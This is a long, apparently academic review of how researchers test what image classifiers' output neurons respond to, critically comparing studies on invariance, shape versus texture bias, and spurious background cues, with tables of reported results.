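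In a middle layer of VGG-19, the method increased the smallest distance between images by a factor of 2 to 100 while reducing activation by at most 10%. Neurons in a copy of the network with random weights were much less invariant, so training must have produced the invariance.

Cadena and colleagues tested only early and middle layers. An output neuron's activation depends on the features $h$ in the preceding layer, and $h$ can change in 2,047 independent directions without changing that activation. A very diverse batch of images might therefore exist for almost any output neuron, even one with random weights, if the layers below can produce those features from realistic images. The batch would be evidence about a class concept only if people agreed that all its images showed members of the class.

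### What the logits retain

The methods so far search for images that strongly activate a neuron. Another question is how much information about a photograph remains at the output. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a generator to reconstruct small photographs from all 1,000 logits that an ImageNet classifier produced for each one. They tested it on photographs that neither the generator nor the classifier had trained on.

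The generator mostly recovered the colours, textures and background of the original image, but it could not recover whether the object faced left or right, exactly where its parts were, or how many objects there were. The researchers suggest that the classifiers lost direction and position because they were trained on mirrored and shifted copies of photographs.

The generator can produce plausible fur, but its only information about a particular dog is the logits, so if the fur has the right colour, that colour must have come from the logits. Under complete neural collapse, all photographs of one breed would give the same logits, and the reconstructions could not reflect their differences. The features of new photographs therefore don't collapse completely.

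This doesn't mean that any single output neuron depends on colour. The bell pepper logit may be the same for red and green peppers while the cucumber and tomato logits distinguish them. Testing the bell pepper neuron requires comparing its own logit across peppers of different colours.

The reconstructions also miss things that the classifier uses. Teterwak and colleagues put reconstructions of correctly classified photographs back through a standard ResNet-152, which classified only 49% of them correctly. The figure was 54% for a robust classifier, one trained to keep its answer under small, deliberately chosen changes to the image. Four people compared reconstructions of 64 photographs and judged those from the robust network closer to the original in 76.5% of cases. Robust training seems to preserve more detail unrelated to the class, although one would expect it to preserve less if better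 classifiers simply discarded more.

### Training a new network on synthesised images

If synthesised images contain most of the variety within the classes, a new network should be able to learn the classes from them. Yin, Molchanov and colleagues tested this in *Dreaming to Distill* (2019) with a method called DeepInversion. They synthesised images from a trained network (the teacher), trained a new network (the student) on them to match the teacher's output probabilities, and tested the student on real photographs.

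DeepInversion combines a search for images of a chosen class with smoothness and length penalties and one further term. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the activations and store the mean and variance of each channel over the training images. The further term penalises a batch of synthesised images $\hat{x}$ for departing from these stored values:

$$\sum_l \lVert \mu_l(\hat{x}) - \mu_l^{\text{stored}} \rVert_2 + \sum_l \lVert \sigma_l^2(\hat{x}) - \sigma_l^{2,\,\text{stored}} \rVert_2$$

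where $l$ runs over the layers. On CIFAR-10, with a teacher that classified 92.3% of photographs correctly, the student's accuracy depended heavily on these stored statistics.

| How the images were made | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Search for the class alone | 13.6% |
| Smoothness and length penalties added | 36.6% |
| Stored statistics added | 84.2% |
| Images on which teacher and student disagree added | 90.8% |

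A student trained on images synthesised only to activate the output neurons did little better than the 10% accuracy expected from guessing. Most of the improvement came from using information about the training data stored in the inner layers. On ImageNet, a student trained on 140,000 DeepInversion images and no photographs reached 73.8% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for its teacher.

Two other results in the same study count against concluding that the synthesised images show nearly the full variety of every class. A student that Yin and colleagues trained on 127,000 photographs from MS COCO, a different collection, reached 72.3% accuracy, against 68.0% for one trained on DeepInversion images for the same number of passes through the data. The COCO photographs had no ImageNet labels, so the student must have learned the classes from the teacher's probabilities. On CIFAR-10, a student trained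 on a rival method's images, which Yin and colleagues call "unrecognizable", reached 92.2%. DeepInversion reached 91.4% with the same kind of teacher and student, before Yin and colleagues added images on which the teacher and student disagree.

A student's overall accuracy is therefore poor evidence about the images, and even poorer about one output neuron. Accuracy for each facet would be more informative. If a student recognised red peppers but not green ones, that would suggest the synthesised images lacked green peppers. Yin and colleagues also noticed that their images had rather uniform colours and backgrounds, which they suspect comes from either the classifier's simplified use of backgrounds or the shared starting noise.

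### When the object changes and the logits do not

A neuron can also be invariant to changes that alter the class. In the toy example, the change $(1, 2)$ turned a red pepper into a green one. If the same change turned a pepper into a tomato, the bell pepper logit would wrongly stay at 5.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, looked for such failures with a network that turns an image into an equally long list of numbers and can run backwards to recover the image exactly. The first 1,000 numbers are the logits, and the classifier ignores the rest. The researchers combined the logits from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the logits of the first. They could combine almost any image content with any set of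 logits, although the network was about as accurate on ImageNet as VGG19 or ResNet18.

To check whether this failure was peculiar to reversible networks, Jacobsen and colleagues adjusted images until a standard ResNet-152 gave them approximately the same logits as a different photograph, and found the same failure. But an image made this way may be little more than an adversarial example. They acknowledge that the same image can count as either this failure or an adversarial example, depending on which photograph it is compared with. These images are therefore little evidence of how the network treats an ordinary photograph of a tomato.

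Their experiment with handwritten digits avoids this problem. They gave every training image a cue that identified its digit, either a single pixel whose position indicated the class or a background texture unique to that class. In the test images, they removed the pixel or assigned the textures at random.

| Network and training | Errors without the pixel | Errors with random textures |
|---|---|---|
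| ResNet, ordinary training | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Reversible network, ordinary training | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Reversible network, modified training | 34.7% | 60.0% |

All of these networks made almost no errors while the cue was present. Ordinary training left them largely insensitive to the shape of the digit, because the cue was enough to lower the loss. The modified training adds a second classifier to predict the digit from the numbers the first one does not use, and penalises the network when the second classifier succeeds. This considerably reduced the errors made without the cue, but even the better of the two results is far worse than the near-perfect score with it.

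A class concept requires the right invariances. The label should stay the same under any change that leaves a pepper a pepper, but the bell pepper logit should fall relative to the other classes' logits when the pepper becomes a tomato. A neuron whose logit never changed would be as invariant as possible, but useless. The weights don't show which changes preserve the class, so someone has to judge the pictures, as people do in the later experiments on model metamers, images synthesised to match a photograph's activations. A fair test would pair each red pepper with a green or stuffed one, and also with a tomato of the same colour in the same setting.

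## Does the neuron respond to whole objects or to textures and parts?

An image synthesised for the baseball neuron may be covered in stitching, but that doesn't show whether the neuron also uses the shape of the ball, because the search that produces the image adds whatever raises the neuron's score most easily. Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding in advance what an image will contain. They might combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, or keep an object's outline and remove everything inside it, and then record which class the network scores highest. These images are also synthetic, but researchers design them without using the neuron's response.

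### Cat shape, elephant skin

The best-known images of this kind come from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (a CNN is a convolutional neural network). Their cue-conflict images combine one class's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The researchers made these images with style transfer, which adjusts an image until its content matches one picture and its style matches another. Content here means the features a network detects at each position, and style means which features tend to occur together, wherever they are.

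The team chose 16 everyday categories and collected 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 of textures, keeping only pictures that all four tested networks classified correctly. They made 1,280 images, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. The team excluded 80 of these from the analysis because their shape and texture came from the same category. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and picked one of the 16 categories.

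Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

People kept a substantial shape bias even when Geirhos and colleagues told another group to ignore the shapes and choose the texture.

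The networks rely more on texture than shape largely because of their training data. The team repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%. The architecture can therefore learn to use shape, but training on ordinary photographs does little to make it do so.

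### Answers that match neither cue

The formula ignores every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. Suppose three invented networks each classify 100 cue-conflict images:

| Network | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60 | 20 | 25% |
| B | 4 | 12 | 84 | 25% |
| C | 20 | 5 | 75 | 80% |

A and B have the same shape bias, although B hardly recognises anything. C gives exactly as many shape answers as A, and looks far more shape-based only because it is worse at recognising textures.

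The shape bias measured in real networks also depends on which classes are allowed as answers. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that many of their images seemed hard to recognise for both people and networks. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested a range of convolutional networks on these images and took the top label from all 1,000 classes. On average, it matched the shape for 4% of images and the texture for 21%. When they allowed only a preselected set of classes, the figures rose to 20% and 30%. Putting these averages into the formula gives a shape bias of 16% with all 1,000 classes and 40% with the preselected set.

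Shape bias depends on which output neuron has the largest logit, which is another problem for anyone studying a single neuron. Suppose a cat's shape adds 6 to the cat neuron's logit and its fur adds 4, while an elephant's shape adds 3 to the elephant neuron's logit and its skin adds 8.

| Image | Cat logit | Elephant logit | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat shape, elephant skin | 6 | 8 | elephant (texture) |
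| Elephant shape, cat fur | 4 | 3 | cat (texture) |

The network's shape bias is 0%, yet its cat neuron responds more strongly to shape than to texture. The network classifies the first image as an elephant because the elephant neuron responds strongly to skin, and the second as a cat because the elephant neuron responds weakly to shape. Supporting a claim about the cat neuron therefore requires the cat logits, which published studies of shape bias rarely report.

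### Silhouettes and altered outlines

*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018) reports several attempts to isolate shape. The table gives the results for VGG-19, a deeper relative of VGG-16.

| Image | Shape's class ranked first | Shape's class in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette filled with another object's texture | 5 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
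| Glass figurine | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Outline drawing | 0 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Black silhouette | 12 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

For the filled silhouettes, VGG-19's top answer matched the shape in 5 of 40 cases, the texture in 4 and neither in 31. The formula would therefore give it a shape bias of 56%, although most of its answers matched neither cue. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later article by the same group, summarises the result as networks classifying by texture when the cues conflict, a stronger claim than these numbers support.

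When Baker and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the two competing labels, the shape's label was more probable for 14 of 20 manufactured objects but only 3 of 20 animals. They suggest this is because tools and instruments often have a distinctive local contour, such as the claw of a hammer, whereas animals differ more in their overall proportions. A single shape-bias score for the whole network would hide this difference between its neurons.

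The failure on outline drawings is weak evidence that the network can't use shape, because its training photographs look nothing like thin black lines on white. "Envelope" was among its top two predictions for 14 of the 40 drawings. The colour of silhouettes also affected accuracy. VGG-19 put the right class in its top five for 20 black silhouettes, but only 9 red and 7 white ones.

A more direct experiment used six silhouettes that VGG-19 recognised. Baker and colleagues first rearranged the parts of each object, which destroyed its overall form but kept most of its local contours. VGG-19 still had the right class in its top five for five of the six objects, and it labelled the scrambled shirt "sweatshirt". People who saw the scrambled objects for one second named 23% of them. The researchers then kept the overall form but gave the edges small saw-teeth. People named 92% of these objects,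 but VGG-19 had the right class in its top five for none of them.

They concluded that such networks use local pieces of contour and have no access to global shape. For such a small set, the rearranged silhouettes are good evidence that the networks use local contour. But the correct class was on average more than twice as probable for the intact silhouettes, so either the arrangement mattered or the scrambling damaged some local contours. The saw-toothed shapes are harder to interpret because the teeth add misleading evidence. VGG-19 often labelled these shapes as curly-haired dogs, so it may have responded to overall form, but too weakly to determine the label.

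### Classifying from small patches

How accurate could a network be if it had no access to global shape at all? Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built such networks by modifying ResNet-50. Their BagNets compute features $h_i$ separately for each small patch $i$ of the image, work out a score for every class from each patch, and average the scores over all $N$ patches:

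$$z_c = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( w_c \cdot h_i + b_c \right)$$

The average doesn't depend on the order of the patches, so a BagNet's bicycle neuron can't detect whether the wheels are attached to a frame. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would activate it more strongly than a photograph of a bicycle. This follows from a BagNet's design, but the experiment with repeated parts in fooling images didn't show whether ordinary networks behave this way.

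The next table gives top-five accuracy on ImageNet, the share of photographs for which the right class is among the five with the highest scores. The figures for the smallest patches and for ResNet-50 come from Geirhos and colleagues.

| Network | Share of the image in one patch | Top-five accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 0.2% | 70.0% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 0.6% | 80.5% |
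| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 2.2% | 87.6% |
| ResNet-50 | no such limit | 92.9% |

A network can thus classify most ImageNet photographs without using information about how the parts fit together, so high accuracy on ImageNet is no evidence that a network's output neurons respond to whole objects. Some of the useful patches don't show the object at all. Many photographs of the tench, a fish, show an angler holding it up, and the BagNets often identified the class from the angler's fingers.

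BagNets ignore global structure by design, so they don't show that ordinary networks ignore it too. Brendel and Bethge therefore tested ordinary networks for similar behaviour. When they scrambled photographs with a method that keeps the texture but not the layout, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. They also covered several separate patches of a photograph, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the combined effect on the logit equals the sum of the individual effects if the patches are far enough apart. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for patches more than 30 pixels apart, but less so of deeper and more accurate networks. Results for VGG, including those from the silhouettes, may therefore not carry over to those networks.

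ResNet-50 can also use features much larger than small patches when local texture is no help, as in the repainted photographs. Geirhos and colleagues trained it on those photographs to 79.0% top-five accuracy, while a BagNet with 9-pixel patches reached 10.0% after the same training.

### Removing one cue at a time

Making shape and texture conflict shows which cue a network prefers, but a network that prefers texture may still recognise shape well when texture is missing. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection and adds three about the images and the procedure. The textures include colours and pieces of contour (the "bottle" texture, for example, is a picture of many bottles side by side). Style transfer also spreads the texture over the background, so it covers more of the image than the object does. And the people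 in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have biased them towards shape.

They instead weakened one cue in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They shuffled the squares of a 3 by 3 or 6 by 6 grid, smoothed away fine texture while keeping the edges, or removed the colour. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs in 16 categories. Each figure is the accuracy on altered photographs divided by the accuracy on the unaltered ones.

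| | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer convolutional network) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| ViT (a vision transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

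Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts, and that modern training reduces this reliance. The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when they cut up the parts than when they smoothed the texture.

The comparison between texture and local shape is uneven because, by the team's measurements, the smoothing left about half of the fine texture in place, whereas the 6 by 6 shuffle removed more than 80% of the measured shape information. Shuffling also creates false edges where the squares meet, which the team lists as a limitation. These edges may partly explain why the basic ResNet-50 kept only 28% of its accuracy, even though the squares are about 37 pixels wide, slightly larger than the patches from which a BagNet classifies photographs well. The ResNet-50 may also combine information over larger distances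 than a BagNet does.

The first column is weak evidence about whether a person or network can use global shape. People can, yet they kept 97% of their accuracy because squares a third of the image wide usually show enough of an animal or a truck to identify it. A small loss means that the remaining cues were sufficient, even if the person or network also uses global shape when it is available.

Kim and colleagues instead showed networks each cue alone. They chose ten classes that people know by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people know by texture, such as strawberries. For each image they recorded the reciprocal of the right class's rank, which is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on. The average for each cue measures how well a network uses that cue, regardless of how it uses the other. Texture accounted for 49% of ResNet-50's combined score, whereas the cue-conflict images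 suggest 77%. The even balance depends partly on which classes the researchers picked, so the separate scores for shape and texture are more informative. Training networks to resist small adversarial changes raised their shape bias on the cue-conflict images but did not make them better at using shape.

### The same pieces in two arrangements

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests directly whether a network can identify an object from the arrangement of its parts, which none of the earlier tests does. Its test images come in pairs made of the same 16 square pieces, arranged in one image to look like a wolf, for example, and in the other to look like an elephant. A diffusion model makes each pair by removing noise from both arrangements at once, so that the pieces fit both animals.

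A network scores a point only if it classifies both images correctly. With nine categories, guessing would succeed about 1% of the time. A network that merely adds up evidence from the pieces would give both images the same answer and fail, and BagNets did score close to chance.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.6%, while SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained to match pictures with text, scored 77.8%, although the two were about equally accurate on ImageNet photographs. Three methods raised shape bias considerably but had little or no effect on this score: training on repainted photographs, training against adversarial changes, and silencing all but the most active neurons in each layer. Across all the models, shape bias accounted for about 41% of the variation in the score.

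This is the clearest evidence that a network can have a high shape bias without using global shape. It can choose "cat" for a cat with elephant skin because it recognises the ears. The anagrams imitate black paint on grey, so a network might also fail on them because the style is unfamiliar. But an experiment on DINOv2, a general-purpose vision transformer that scored 61.1%, supports the view that the score reflects how the parts are arranged. The score collapsed when the researchers let each patch in a middle layer exchange information only with nearby patches, and hardly changed when they blocked exchange with nearby patches instead.

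### Larger models and generative classifiers

Several larger models have a shape bias close to that of people. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, tested three text-to-image models. Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models and can classify images in much the same way as the one tested on Waterbirds, but with a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog" in place of each class label. Parti, which generates an image piece by piece, computes how probable the picture is for each prompt. The last column gives accuracy on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs.

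| Classifier | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% |
| Parti | 92% | 58% |
| ViT-22B (a very large vision transformer) | 87% | 80% |
| CLIP, one prompt per class | 80% | 55% |
| CLIP, 80 prompts per class | 57% | 71% |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% |
| ResNet-50, noise added in training and testing | 78% | 43% |

The generative models have no neuron for each class, so their scores are not evidence about output neurons. The scores also do not show that modelling whole images leads a classifier to use shape. Jaini and colleagues suspected that noise hides fine texture and leaves mainly coarse structure, so they trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on images with similar noise. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 78% without any generative training, but its accuracy on altered images fell from 56% to 43%.

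The same image features can support a strong or a weak preference for shape, depending on the class weights in the final layer. CLIP scores a class by comparing the image's features with features computed from a prompt, which take the place of an output neuron's weights. Changing from one prompt to 80 does not change the image's features, but it lowered shape bias from 80% to 57% and raised accuracy on altered images from 55% to 71%.

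### When shape is not what defines the class

Even a neuron that responded perfectly to global shape might not have learned a class concept. A cat-shaped biscuit has the outline of a cat but is not a cat, so a neuron that gives it a high logit fails the requirement that the logit stay low when the object is absent. The cue-conflict test would count the same response to shape in the network's favour. Its designers did not claim that this response shows a class concept, and they told participants that there was no right or wrong answer, because a cat with elephant skin has no true class.

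Shape also matters more for some classes than for others. People can recognise an hourglass by its shape whatever it is made of, but brain coral is easier to recognise by its surface than by its outline, so a brain coral neuron that ignored texture would be less accurate. Many classes also have no single shape. A cat curled up asleep has a very different outline from a leaping cat, and a neuron that responded only to the standing cats typical of cue-conflict images could have a shape bias of 100% and still not respond to either.

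## Can synthesised images expose reliance on background and context?

In 2015, researchers at Google synthesised images for the "dumbbell" neuron of an image classifier. The images showed dumbbells with arms attached, which photographs of dumbbells often include. Synthesising images that score highly can evidently reveal context that nobody had thought to test.

*Human-Aligned Deep Learning* (Carloni, 2025) reports similar images from Inception-V3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The images for "hammer", "nail" and "screw" contained shapes like fingers, hands and arms, and the image for "plate" contained forks, knives and glasses. In the image for "llama", Carloni saw the diamond-shaped mesh of the metal fences that llamas often stand behind in photographs. The people and blue ocean in CaffeNet's early images for "swimming trunks" are similar context.

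Carloni's image prior consisted of a smoothness penalty, small random shifts and limits on the pixel values. None of these favours fences, so the mesh probably came from the network. If the prior had been a generator, the fence might have come from the generator instead. However, Carloni identified the fences and fingers by eye, already knowing the class of each image.

### What a fence in the image establishes

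Suppose a llama neuron's logit depends only on whether the image shows a llama ($l$ is 1 or 0) and whether it shows a fence ($f$ is 1 or 0). Suppose also that the highest rival logit is always 4. The table gives the logits of three invented neurons for three photographs.

| Logit of the llama neuron | Llama behind a fence | Llama in an open field | Fence without a llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8l + f$ | 9 | 8 | 1 |
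| $3l + 3f$ | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| $l + 6f$ | 7 | 1 | 6 |

A search for the highest logit would produce an image of a llama and a fence for all of these neurons, because all the weights are positive (as in the mower example). But the neuron in the top row hardly uses the fence. The one in the middle row outscores the other classes only when the llama and the fence appear together. The one in the bottom row fails to identify the llama in the field but responds to an empty enclosure. A fence in a synthesised image therefore only suggests that the neuron relies on fences, and testing this requires pictures that show the llama and the fence separately.

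Researchers did test a suggestion of this kind for one video classifier. The clips they synthesised had no sensible frame order, which suggested that the classifier ignored order, and they confirmed this by shuffling the frames of real clips. Some video classifiers ignore order by design. One that Nguyen and colleagues studied with their generator scores each frame separately and averages the scores, so frame order cannot affect the result.

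### When nobody knows what to look for

Carloni needed only common sense to decide that a fence isn't part of a llama, but common sense helps much less with medical images. Carloni trained VGG16 to tell male from female patients by their chest X-rays, a task chosen to reveal shortcuts. Accuracy rose from 79.8% with only the last layer trained to 95.8% with all layers retrained, but the images synthesised for the two output neurons became more abstract.

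Carloni then added priors that favoured left-right symmetry and the brightness, noise and mix of coarse and fine detail found in real X-rays. The images generally became no easier to interpret. The network was 95.8% accurate, so it must have been using something in the X-rays, but the synthesised images gave no usable hint of what it was. Activation maximisation can therefore fail to reveal a cue simply because people can't recognise it.

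### Collecting cues class by class

Singla and Feizi (2022) looked for spurious features systematically in *Salient ImageNet*. For each class, they examined the five most important features of a robust ResNet-50 in the layer just below the output neurons. This layer is a natural place to look because the logit is a weighted sum of its features. People then judged whether each feature was core (part of the object) or spurious, using photographs with heatmaps of where the feature responded and images altered by optimisation to strengthen it.

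People classed two of the five features for "marmot" as spurious, and the heatmaps for both centred on rocks. They classed all five features for "dog sled" as spurious. These labels are human judgements of fairly ambiguous pictures, so a method that gives different results isn't necessarily wrong. The labels also don't show what the network would output if the rocks were missing.

Neuhaus and colleagues (2023) then tested the cues with photographs. Their *Spurious ImageNet* has 75 images for each of 100 classes, each showing a cue without the object. To find the cues, they multiplied every feature of a robust network by its weight for the class, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of these weighted features that vary most across a set of images. This left only a few candidates for people to check. The photographs test the absence requirement directly. If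 a network labels a photograph of a flower "hummingbird", its hummingbird output has responded with no hummingbird in the image.

In *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* (2024), MaungMaung, Nguyen and colleagues ran four classifiers on these photographs: two versions of ResNet-50, a robust ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. To generate new images of the same cues, they selected six photographs per class that misled all four classifiers, trained Stable Diffusion further on them, and used it to produce 75 more images. The table gives the lowest and highest share of images that the classifiers assigned to the class.

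| Class | Photographs of the cue | Generated images of the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird | 33–93% | 60–100% |
| Freight car | 73–99% | 95–100% |
| Fireboat | 45–68% | 80–85% |
| Gondola | 49–99% | 100% |
| Flagpole | 95–100% | 99–100% |
| Koala | 39–51% | 52–79% |

The photographs show that networks of quite different designs have shortcuts for these six classes, although the strength of a shortcut can differ greatly between networks. The 93% for hummingbirds came from the robust network and the 33% from the vision transformer. Part of that gap may arise because Neuhaus and colleagues used a robust network to find the cues. The higher figures for generated images are less surprising given that the six photographs they were based on had already misled every classifier in the test.

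MaungMaung and colleagues then varied the hummingbird cue. The network classified both a red flower and a red bird feeder as a hummingbird. Changing the flower's colour changed the label, and when they transferred the look of the red flower to a backpack, the network did not classify it as a hummingbird. The cue was a combination of colour and object rather than either alone, which a single synthesised image of a red flower could not have shown. When they asked for the flower on a beach or in a market and the new setting was clearly visible, the generated images no longer misled all the classifiers, so context also mattered. The experiment used only a handful of images, but it is a good example of how to test what a synthesised image suggests.

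### Searching through a text prompt

These datasets depend on people to name or check the cues. In *DiffExplainer*, Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024) try to automate both finding the cues and judging them. Their method works like the search through a generator's code, but it adjusts the prompt of a text-to-image diffusion model. At least one entry in the prompt is a list of numbers in place of a word, and the search changes these numbers to lower the cross-entropy loss for the chosen class. Every step generates an image from fresh random noise, so the resulting prompt can generate many images instead of fitting one in particular.

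This search produced flowers without a bee for CaffeNet's "bee" neuron, although the older generator of Nguyen and colleagues had produced bees for it. The search also produced dogs, snow and trees for "dog sled", and the flag of the United States for "flagpole". Pennisi and colleagues argue that such biases don't show up with the older generator because it can produce only what it learned from its training images.

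The flowers are good evidence that CaffeNet can classify an image as "bee" when no bee is present, provided that it does classify the finished images that way. They don't show that the older image was wrong. A neuron that responds to both bees and flowers could yield either picture, depending on where the search starts, and Pennisi and colleagues acknowledge that their search sometimes reaches a poor local solution. The search also targets the probability rather than the logit, so lower scores for other classes may explain part of the result.

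For the automatic verdict, Pennisi and colleagues used the same five features per class as Salient ImageNet. They searched for images that raised both the feature's activation and the class probability, generated ten, and used a segmentation model to mark the pixels belonging to the named object. They classed the feature as core if the object covered a large enough share of the image on average, and as spurious otherwise.

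Pennisi and colleagues compared these verdicts with the human labels for 90 classes, 15 for each possible number of spurious features from none to five. For classes of animate things, agreement exceeded 80% when people had given all five features the same label. For classes with a mixture of core and spurious features, it was about 50%, roughly the level expected by chance. They attribute the low agreement to errors in the human labels, but their procedure could also explain it. The search also has to raise the class probability, so an image for the rock feature may well include a marmot, and the method will then class the rocks as core. If the verdict depended mostly on the class and hardly on the individual feature, we would expect high agreement for uniform classes and chance agreement for mixed ones. The rule would also count a small bee on a large flower as spurious.

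### Prompts made of real words

The prompts that DiffExplainer finds need not correspond to any words. *DEXTER* describes a successor whose prompts are made of real words. It uses a language model to fill in the blanks of a sentence, gives the sentence to Stable Diffusion, and adjusts the input to the language model until the classifier assigns a high probability to the class. A second AI model then describes 50 of the images in words and, from these descriptions, writes a report judging what the classifier seems to rely on.

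The researchers compared DEXTER's prompts with a baseline that used only the class name. They used a robust ResNet-50 and 30 classes. People had associated half of these classes with core features and the other half with spurious ones. The table shows the average number of images, out of 100, that activated the intended class.

| Source of the prompt | Classes with core features | Classes with spurious features |
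|---|---|---|
| Class name alone | 86 | 43 |
| Description written by ChatGPT | 79 | 41 |
| Caption based on DiffExplainer | 48 | 33 |
| DEXTER | 88 | 63 |

For classes with core features, the optimised prompts did hardly better than the class name, so those images reveal little beyond what the diffusion model would have drawn anyway. The other column is more useful because the classifier recognised less than half of the images generated from the class name, and the optimised prompts raised that share by 20 percentage points. The words added to those prompts may show which context the classifier relies on. However, the results varied so much between classes that some of the gain may be due to chance.

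A further test used Waterbirds and CelebA, where the spurious features are known. The researchers took the words DEXTER had found, selected the photographs that matched them, and trained a new classifier to do well on those groups. Accuracy on the worst group was 90.5% for Waterbirds and 91.3% for CelebA, compared with 62.6% and 47.7% after ordinary training. Training with the true group labels gave 89.9% and 90.0%. The words must have separated the groups about as well as the true labels did, which is the best evidence so far that a synthesis method can find a real shortcut. This evidence is indirect, because the classifier could reach good accuracy even if the words didn't name the cue. Each benchmark also has one strong, well-known cue.

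### An agent that tests its own guess

None of these methods checks whether the neuron needs the context that appears in its images. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues built this check into the search in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025). Their system, SAIA, is a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) that can run the classifier, generate images from text and edit existing ones. It searches for whatever raises the classifier's score for a chosen object.

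SAIA first proposes a cue and tests it, for example by changing the colour of a suit and recording the new score. Once it has an explanation, it generates two sets of images that all contain the object, one with the cue and one without. If the average scores of the two sets are too close, it looks at the exceptions, revises the explanation and begins again. It can do this up to ten times but usually stops after two to four rounds. In one run, its first explanation was that a classifier recognised teddy bears in educational settings. The highest scores came from images where a child was playing with the bear, so the agent revised its explanation to reflect this.

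Tests with SAIA indicated that CLIP's score for "teacher" depended on a classroom background and its score for "scientist" on a traditional laboratory. They also linked how well YOLOv8, a network that locates objects in street scenes, detected pedestrians to the presence of a crossing. In each case, new images with the cue scored higher than new images without it. This is stronger evidence than a classroom appearing in a synthesised picture, because it shows that removing the classroom lowers the score. However, asking the image generator for a teacher outside a classroom may also change the person's clothes and posture.

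### Planting a cue and trying to find it

It's hard to tell how many shortcuts a method misses in an ordinary network, because nobody has a complete list of the network's shortcuts. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a cue themselves. Casper and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark in which people try to identify planted cues using interpretability tools, including synthesised images.

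Pennisi and colleagues made ethnicity a cue for age by training a network to estimate age from faces, with each age group drawn from a single ethnic group. The images they synthesised for each age showed the corresponding ethnic group. This was an easy test because the cue predicted the label perfectly. The evidence is a set of example images.

DEXTER used a weaker cue. It compared two classifiers trained to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties. The training data for one overrepresented men in one age group and women in the other, while the data for the other classifier was balanced. People rated the automatic reports at about 4 out of 5, but they had been told about the biases beforehand, so the ratings don't show that a reader would have discovered them. Each report was also compared with one based on the training photographs. With 1 as the maximum similarity, the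 reports for the biased classifier scored 0.92 and 0.91, and those for the balanced one scored 0.85 and 0.91. Because the scores are nearly as high for the balanced classifier, they are weak evidence that the reports can reveal a bias.

Li and colleagues built 130 test systems with 18 types of cue. Each combines an existing object detector with a second network that checks for the cue, such as a beach behind a bird. If the detector finds no bird, the system returns a low score. If the detector finds a bird but the second network finds no beach, the system reduces the score by an amount the researchers choose.

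Li and colleagues measured how well an explanation predicted the scores of 20 new images. SAIA's explanations improved over successive rounds and ended up predicting the scores better than those of three rival methods. In another test, a language model compared the explanations with the true cue, and picked SAIA's over a rival's only about 60% of the time, even for the strongest cues. SAIA's explanations were also less accurate when the cue contradicted ordinary expectations, as with an apron detector that gives higher scores to aprons worn by men. Li and colleagues suspect that the expectations of SAIA's own language model narrow its guesses.

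Unlike real classifiers, these systems cannot give a high score without the object, so the benchmark contains no case like the flower classified as a hummingbird. SAIA's own check has the same gap, because both sets of images contain the object. The results are evidence about whether a neuron needs a cue, but not about whether the cue alone would be enough.

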